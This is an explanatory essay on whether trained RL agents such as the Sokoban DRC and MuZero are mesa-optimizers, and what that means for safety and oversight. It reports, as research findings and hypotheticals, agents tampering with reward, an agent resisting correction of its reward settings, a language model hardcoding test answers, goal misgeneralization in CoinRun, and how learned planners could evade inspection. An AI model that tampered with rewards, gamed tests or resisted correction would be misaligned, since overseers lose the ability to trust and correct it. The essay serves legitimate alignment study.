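A sceptic could describe the same findings without the word "search". Activation spreads along open squares, weakens with distance and retreats from walls. The kernels that produce this pattern suit a game in which boxes move one square at a time. They failed on large boards until the researchers scaled up the weights.

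Hubinger and colleagues offer a way to think about the difference between heuristics and search, which is to ask when the optimization happened. They measure it in bits, with one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Suppose training can spend P bits on an environment with N kinds of level, each of which needs a completely different policy. Giving the network a search that contributes x bits on every level uses up f(x) of them. The total for each level is then:

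(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. A search that provides 100 bits then uses all of P and gives every level 100 bits. With 5 kinds of level, using all of P for heuristics is better because each level gets 200 bits. With 100 kinds, search is better because heuristics give each level only 10 bits.

We can't use the calculation to predict what happens in Sokoban, where the same rules about walls and corners help on every level. But it does suggest that an agent can combine tuned rules with search, as the DRC seems to do. Training fixed the DRC's preference for going straight. After the network receives a level, it computes where a particular route has to turn and which route to try after hitting a wall.

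*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* does not answer the sceptic directly. Its abstract uses the cautious term "planning-like", and it lists as a limitation that other architectures or games might produce a different algorithm. A defender could add that the 2019 definition does not require generality. A program that solves mazes by marking every reachable square is running a standard search, even though it can do nothing else. This seems right, so spreading activation is not an objection in itself, and the sceptic has to show that the planner does not score the alternatives.

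### Does it compare too few plans?

Researchers have not observed the network completing several solutions and choosing the best, which is what many people picture when they hear "search". This is a reason to doubt that it is a mesa-optimizer, and the definition in Taufeeque and colleagues' slides strengthens the doubt because it requires many plans. The 2019 definition sets no minimum number, however, so repeatedly improving a single plan may be enough. Gradient descent, the standard example of a base optimizer, holds only one set of weights at a time and repeatedly improves it. Sommer and Schilling's RP1 revises a single plan in the same way.

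An optimizer can therefore hold just one plan. But gradient descent has a loss function, and RP1 has a critic that estimates the distance to the goal. Each uses its score to determine how to change its one candidate. Whether the DRC has a comparable score is again a question about its objective.

### Can anyone find the objective or change it?

In a program with a separate objective, an engineer can replace the goal without changing the search. The DRC has no obvious place to do this. The mechanism that directs boxes to targets is spread over encoder kernels, object channels and connections between path channels in three layers. Copying a target's activations to an empty square might send a box there, but only by making the network represent a target on that square. An engineer would probably have to change many kernels together to give the network a goal other than reaching targets, and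 nobody has reported doing so.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* replies in part by comparing path strength to a Q function, since path strength evaluates moves at particular squares. The paper also notes that this learned value leaves out the step cost in the training reward. But its closing remarks on social impact express the hope that future research will identify a network's goal, so the paper seems to treat that work as unfinished.

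The missing step cost is ambiguous evidence. If the network has an objective, that objective differs from the reward used to train it. But the result also fits a network that has no objective for route length and usually takes the first route to connect, without scoring routes by length.

A defender could also point out that Hubinger and colleagues call human brains mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, although nobody can show where a brain stores its objective or replace it with another. This is a fair reply to the demand for a swappable objective, but there must still be evidence that an objective exists. For humans, that evidence comes partly from people's ability to pursue a goal by means they have never tried.

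An experiment could help decide whether the network scores routes or runs a race between them. Researchers could build levels with two routes of equal length and equal initial strength, one of which would trap a second box. Swapping the routes' positions between levels would cancel out the network's preferences for certain directions. If the network consistently chose the harmless route, something in it would have to be responding to consequences beyond the route itself.

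### Is MuZero a mesa-optimizer?

MuZero easily meets all five clauses, so it is certainly an optimizer. It searches sequences of actions, scores them with reward and value predictions that anyone can print, and draws its move from the resulting visit counts. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer is less clear, because people wrote the search algorithm but training produced everything the search uses.

Hubinger and colleagues published their paper five months before MuZero appeared, so we have to infer MuZero's status from what they write about similar systems. They describe TreeQN as an optimizer "by design" and contrast it with a network that might learn a similar algorithm on its own. They also write that the best programs for Go, chess and shogi involve "explicitly making an optimizer", with a hard-coded tree search and learned heuristics. Going by these descriptions, MuZero is also an optimizer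 by design.

In a later passage, however, Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining a hard-coded optimization algorithm with a model trained to predict the base objective, which is close to a description of MuZero. They still call such a system a "mesa-optimizer" and its objective a "mesa-objective". In their view, this design gives programmers more control over the objective, but a learned prediction of reward can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

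MuZero is a mesa-optimizer only if the term covers every trained system that optimizes, including those whose search was written by people. MuZero's designers wrote its search, so it is not an example of unintended optimization. However, the search uses an objective that was learned in training, and that objective can differ from the real reward. In the LoCA experiments, for instance, MuZero's value network kept steering it towards a terminal state whose reward had fallen. MuZero is therefore best described as a designed optimizer with a learned objective.

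MuZero's policy network might also have learned a search of its own, which would run inside each step of the programmed search. Hubinger and colleagues expected hard-coded search to reduce the need for learned search. Yet Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, which also has a programmed tree search. Their tests did not show that the network compares several lines of play, so it remains unclear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. The same tests would be worth running on MuZero.

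### Reactive policies and Dreamer

A small network that has learned to walk to the nearest pill in Mini PacMan scores each possible move and picks the one with the highest score. It fails the clauses on search and objective, because its scores are the product of training and nothing in it tries out a move or predicts a result. If the moves counted as a space of options and the scores as an objective, an image classifier that outputs its most likely label would also be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers in general are not.

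They also write that a table which learns the correct output for every input separately "will never be a mesa-optimizer". So the table agent in the maze is not one, although it looked like a borderline case because it picks the larger of two stored numbers.

Dreamer uses its model to improve the policy during training but not to choose actions afterwards. This optimization is therefore part of the base optimizer and does not make the policy a mesa-optimizer.

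Dreamer was not designed to search when it acts, but its policy might still have learned to search internally. To find out, an investigator would have to look for plans in the policy's activations and alter them, as Bush and colleagues did in another agent.

### Selection and control

Soon after the 2019 definition appeared, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two different things. A selection process can try any option, get feedback on how good it is and then try another, and only its final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, and every decision along the way matters. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has to steer using its sensor readings and can't go back to try a different path.

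The 2019 definition covers selection but not control, and Demski's examples show how much this excludes. A bottle cap neither selects nor controls. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by correcting errors, and a plant does something similar in a far more complex way, without storing a target in any one place. A guided missile may use a simple model of the world to track its target but steer by formula, without searching. A chess program is a controller because each move in the game is final, but it chooses its moves by selection.

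MuZero belongs with the chess program. The DRC is also a controller, since it can't undo a push, but the process inside it is harder to classify. In a clear case of selection, looking at one option first doesn't change how good another is, whereas in the DRC a route that gets a head start can suppress a better one. The network still has alternatives and rejects some, so "partly selection" seems the fairest description.

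Even a tree search involves some control. Each of MuZero's simulations uses up part of a fixed budget, so a simulation spent on a poor branch can't be recovered. Demski recognises such mixtures and suggests that "selection" and "control" may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. MuZero succeeds as a controller if it wins real games, and as a selector if it finds options that its own model rates highly.

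Demski later applied the distinction to trained networks under the names "mesa-search" and "mesa-control". A mesa-searcher has learned to search, while a mesa-controller has learned to steer towards some outcome by reacting to what it observes. The second category might matter for networks like the LSTM that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task. The LSTM adapted its choices while its weights were frozen, but nobody has shown that it searches, so the 2019 definition may exclude it. It would count as a mesa-controller whether it had learned an algorithm or a fixed rule.

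The main reason to think the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer is too narrow is that a controller without any internal search could still reliably push the world towards an outcome its designers didn't want. Hubinger and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote. They say their real concern is a system that optimizes for a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

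### A definition that ignores the inside

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines optimization without mentioning an optimizer. An optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting conditions, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target conditions, even if disturbed along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². At each step, it subtracts 0.001 times the slope, 4x(x² − 2), from its current estimate. At an estimate of 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate with 2 while the program is running, the slope becomes 16 and the next estimate is 1.984, so the program heads back towards 1.414. Some first guesses are outside the basin, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414,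 and a guess of 100 makes the estimates grow without end.

For Sokoban, the system is the agent and the board together, and the target conditions are the arrangements with every box on a target. The basin contains the positions from which the agent succeeds. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC starts in the basin on 99.3% of unfiltered levels but only 76.6% of medium ones. Within the basin, the system can recover from some disturbances. For example, when Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route, the network formed a detour. Pushing a box into a corner with no target permanently takes the system out of the basin.

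Flint also asks whether a tiny change would make the system pursue a different target, which he calls retargetability. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable if changing a few numbers in its memory makes it move the vase elsewhere. A tree is much less retargetable, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells. Mini and colleagues could often redirect their maze network by raising one activation, so it is closer to the robot. The DRC seems closer to the tree, yet the evidence for planning is much stronger in the DRC than in the maze network, so retargetability and search are separate properties.

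This definition also has drawbacks. It counts a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as an optimizing system, as Flint intends, but by the same reasoning it would count a spreading infection. It is hard to apply to a program that finds a minimum in one step by solving an equation, because the program never moves gradually towards its answer. It also doesn't distinguish between the agents in the maze. The table agent, the search agent and a well-trained network would all return to the food after someone moved them a few squares, so each forms an optimizing system with its surroundings.

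A system that searches can also fail to optimize. A reader commenting on *Selection vs Control* pointed out that a search runs within the system's model of the world, so if the model is wrong, the search may optimize nothing outside it. MuZero was an example after He and colleagues removed its value network and replaced its policy prior with equal probabilities. In Lunar Lander, it kept searching its learned model but failed completely at the game.

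An investigator who reports that an agent "is an optimizer" should therefore say which definition they used. The 2019 definition and Demski's idea of selection are useful for finding out what an agent computes. The idea of control and Flint's definition describe what an agent achieves, and nearly every competent agent satisfies both.

| Agent | Optimizer (2019 definition) | Mesa-optimizer (2019 definition) | Selection inside | Control | Optimizing system with its environment |
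|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of action values | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, once trained |
| Reactive policy | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, where it succeeds |
| Dreamer policy | Open, with no designed search | Open | Open | Yes | Yes, where it succeeds |
| LSTM on the two-step task | Open | Open | Open | Yes | Yes, if the target is choosing the better option |
| Sokoban DRC | Yes on a loose reading of "explicitly represented", open on a strict one | Same as for optimizer | Partly | Yes | Yes, until a fatal push |
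| MuZero | Yes | Only if the term includes designed search | Yes | Yes | Yes, where it succeeds |
| MuZero in Lunar Lander without its prior and value network | Yes | Only if the term includes designed search | Yes | Attempts it and fails | No |

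## What the verdict changes in arguments about safety

People often argue that a system is a mere tool if it does not search for ways to reach a goal. Such a system does only what training built into it and does not work out new routes to a goal, so its developers can learn most of what it will do by testing it in representative situations. It can still do harm, for example if someone misuses it or if training reinforced a bad habit. But a system that searches may find a harmful route that never came up in a test.

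This argument needs a way to tell which systems search, and people often infer this from the training method. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives a good reason to be careful about such inferences. It separates three things that the phrase "reinforcement learning agent" conflates: the developers' work, the training system they build, and the agents that system produces. The training system runs copies of an agent, records the results and computes better weights. Rewards guide this process, but the trained agent need not value them. When researchers train one agent on several Atari games, for instance, they have to keep adjusting the scores from each game to get a useful training signal, so the scores can't be added up to measure how much the agent values each outcome. The product may not even be an agent, since researchers have also used reinforcement learning to design image-recognition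 networks.

Drexler concludes that reinforcement learning systems are not the same as reward-seeking agents. But this distinction also weakens the tool argument, because "model-free" describes only the training process, and the Sokoban DRC learned to plan through model-free training. The tool argument may still hold for a particular system, but that system's developers have to support it with evidence about the trained network.

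Drexler's case for safety relies on limits to a system's tasks, not on the absence of search. He claims that highly capable systems "can safely provide design and planning services". Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond translating the sentence it receives, however much intelligence that takes. A system with a task of limited scope and duration gains nothing from acquiring resources or protecting itself for the long term, and Drexler expects that developers can use training to suppress planning outside the task. The argument still holds after the discovery of learned planners, since the DRC's plans concern one puzzle and end with it. Its weak point is the assumption that a trained system has the limited objective its developers intended.

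### Does the agent aim at reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that trained agents generally don't aim at reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without searching or explicitly representing reward.

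Turner's argument starts from the fact that, in the actor-critic update described earlier, the reward affects only the size and direction of a change to the weights. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to this action, which concern rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but Turner sees no reason why it would press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates. A robot that could foresee the effects might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

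One objection is that training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself.

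Another objection comes from theorems which guarantee that some algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, spreads the value of a large reward back to every state from which the agent can reach it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there to take it. Turner replies that the theorems don't apply to real agents, which can't explore as thoroughly as they require, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

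In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly and include the method used to train the DRC. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment, explicitly maximizes reward, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it. He thinks his main points extend to model-based agents, although their design will substantially affect what they come to value.

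An agent that searches over predicted reward is different because it uses those predictions to choose its actions. Suppose MuZero's networks predict a return of 1 for putting rubbish away and 5 for pressing the button. With enough simulations, its search will favour the button even if training has never made pressing it a habit. MuZero is therefore a reward optimizer in Turner's sense wherever its predictions are accurate. However, its model is unlikely to predict the 5 unless MuZero has already pressed the button or done something similar.

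Critics of Turner's essay object that it omits some of the most capable agents, including AlphaZero and its relatives. They also point out that a model-free algorithm may train a network that runs a model-based algorithm internally. If so, even an agent within the essay's scope could learn to search for reward. This is more plausible because the LSTM on the two-step task used its latest reward to choose.

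The Sokoban DRC gives some support to both sides. Policy-gradient training produced a planner, as the critics say it can. But the signal that selects the DRC's routes appears to leave out part of the reward, so the network seems to plan to get boxes to targets rather than to get reward.

Turner acknowledges that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen computations about reward, because reward is what solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common. He also notes that starting from a pretrained language model changes which computations training can strengthen. His essay contains no experiments, so it is a good argument against assuming that a trained agent aims at reward, but it doesn't show that no trained agent will.

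To find out whether a particular agent aims at reward, an investigator needs situations in which doing the task and earning reward require different actions. Cheating on a test is not enough evidence. A language model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found an unintended way to earn reward, but it might do this because it aims at reward, because it aims to pass tests, or because training reinforced the trick.

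### Would it tamper with its reward signal?

An agent tampers with its reward if it changes the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue that an agent has an incentive to do this only if it can cause the change and the change increases the reward it observes.

Their main example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

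R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond starts at 1 and Θ_rock at −1. Each setting also has a tile on the grid that switches it between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on it. The agent earns the most reward by stepping on the rock tile and then collecting everything.

| Plan | Reward the agent receives at each step | Reward under the original settings |
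|---|---|---|
| Bring one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Switch the rock setting, then bring one diamond and one rock | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A model-free agent can learn the second plan without predicting anything. If it steps on the tile by accident and later receives more reward for its rocks, training reinforces the actions that led there. An agent that learns a model of the reward can also learn this plan. After a few accidental visits to the tile, its model may predict that switching the setting increases reward, and its search will then rank plans that include the switch higher. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude that planning with a model does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper.

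Their solution is to let the agent look up the reward function and score future states by its present settings. An ordinary planner adds up the rewards it expects to receive, whereas this agent uses the settings at the time of choosing, Θ_t, for every future step k:

ordinary planner: Σ R(S_k; Θ_k)

planner with current settings: Σ R(S_k; Θ_t)

In the example, the second planner compares the figures in the right-hand column. Tampering scores 0 and bringing the diamond scores 1, so the planner brings the diamond.

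In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe an experiment in a similar grid, where the agent can push a word to change which objects earn reward. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper. An agent that used the current settings did not, and it earned less reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. This second agent was model-free; it learned one value function for rocks and another for diamonds, and the current settings determined which one it maximized. The solution therefore doesn't require a planner, although the researchers expect it to be easier to build into model-based agents.

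The solution also leaves open whether the agent considers how new settings would change its later actions. If it does, it has an incentive to protect its present settings and may resist a user who wants to correct them. If it doesn't, it has no reason to resist, but it will walk over a tile that switches a setting if the tile lies on its shortest path, even though the new setting will reverse what it does next.

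This analysis covers agents that optimize the objective their designers gave them. Everitt and colleagues leave aside the case in which a trained network has learned its own objective. A DRC has no separate slot for a reward function, so an engineer can't apply their solution to it directly. Freezing its weights after training would stop it from learning new ways to tamper, but the network would keep any habit or plan it had already learned.

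### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent may fail in a new situation because it can no longer act sensibly, or because it acts skilfully towards the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) called the second failure goal misgeneralization and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. They still got past the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

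Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Random placement in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. They also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it less often than that, so the coin must have had some influence on them.

In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the test maze contained a red line and a yellow gem, they went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials (with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points), excluding trials in which the red line was in the way. Training had not determined whether colour or shape should matter.

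These agents were feedforward networks trained by a model-free method, with no planner in their code. The definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require one either. It compares two explanations for the path τ that an agent takes. The first is that the agent pursues some reward function R:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability assigned to each reward function in advance. The second explanation is that the agent follows some fixed policy without a goal, and the path's probability under this explanation is calculated in the same way. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions, and the path has a probability of 0.02 under one and 0 under the other. Then p_agent is 0.01. The path counts as goal-directed if its probability under the second explanation is below 0.01. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its paths are goal-directed on average but its reward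 is low. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only in a small grid, because computing them for the video games is too hard.

An agent can also contain more than one wrong goal. In CoinRun, the policy learned to move right, while the critic learned to assign high value to a location. It may therefore be a mistake to look for a single objective in such a network.

Later researchers found further ways to reduce the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a team repeated the CoinRun result and then trained an agent with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level. That agent found coins anywhere in the level. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports success with an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the right. This agent kept learning in the test levels without rewards, so it had an advantage over Langosco and colleagues' agents, which never saw those levels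 before the test.

### What planning adds to a wrong goal

The CoinRun results don't show whether planning makes goal misgeneralization more likely, because Langosco and colleagues did not compare their agents with planners. A planner would face the same ambiguity in training. If the coin is always beside the wall, MuZero's reward model could fit the training data equally well by predicting reward for reaching the coin or for reaching the wall.

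Planning could make competent pursuit of a wrong goal more common without making wrong goals more common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all agents learn the wrong goal, whether or not they plan. If reactive agents stay competent in 40% of new levels and planners in 80%, then 20% of the reactive cases and 40% of the planning cases combine competence with the wrong goal. In the other wrong-goal cases, the agent gets stuck or dies before it gets far. So planning would mainly make the pursuit more flexible. For example, a planner whose wrong goal was to reach a wall could work out a way around an obstacle it had never met.

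Planning may also change which goals an agent learns. A planner needs a way to score outcomes, and training might favour a simple score that works well in training but fails elsewhere. To test this, researchers could train planners and reactive agents on the same CoinRun levels until both succeed equally often. They could then move the coin to see how many agents of each kind ignore it, and add new obstacles to see how many still reach the wall.

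### Why search may not be the main danger

Many of the dangers associated with planning don't depend on it. Drexler asks what might happen if developers gave a reinforcement learning system full internet access and the objective of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could profit from bets on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Learned reactions could cause some of this harm without any planning, if training had strengthened them and the system had enough access. A system that plans well but can only play Sokoban can do little damage.

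It therefore seems right to ask first what a system can affect, how capable it is and what it pursues. Whether it searches still matters, because this affects how far developers can rely on past tests. A reactive policy that has behaved well in a wide range of situations will probably behave well in similar ones, but a planner can combine familiar actions into a sequence nobody has seen it use. This is a difference of degree, since reactive networks also generalize in unexpected ways, as the maze agents did when they chose the yellow gem.

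### Overseeing explicit and learned planners

A planner that engineers wrote is easier to oversee than one that training produced, because they know where it is.

| Task | Explicit planner, such as MuZero | Learned planner, such as the Sokoban DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Find the planner | Read the code | Guess how the network stores plans, train probes and alter activations |
| See which plans it examines | Print the action sequences with their predicted rewards and values | Decode the routes, with some errors |
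| Test its predictions | Give the model an action and compare the result with the real one | No separate model to query, though researchers have traced part of one in the weights |
| Change its objective | Replace the reward model, then retrain the parts that depend on it | Nobody has reported doing this |
| Stop it planning | Remove the search | Clear the path channels, which also ruins much of its play |

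Taufeeque and colleagues want to narrow this gap. Their long-term aim, set out in 2024, is to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, understand their goals, and modify those goals or the way the networks plan. They have since traced much of one small network's planning, but an overseer of a larger system can't yet count on similar results.

However, engineers can only partly inspect explicit planners. MuZero's hidden states are hard to decode. If an engineer replaced its reward model, its value network and policy prior would still guide the search according to the old rewards until they were retrained too. The policy network may also look ahead by itself, as Leela's does, so an engineer who removes or redirects the programmed search still has to test the remaining network.
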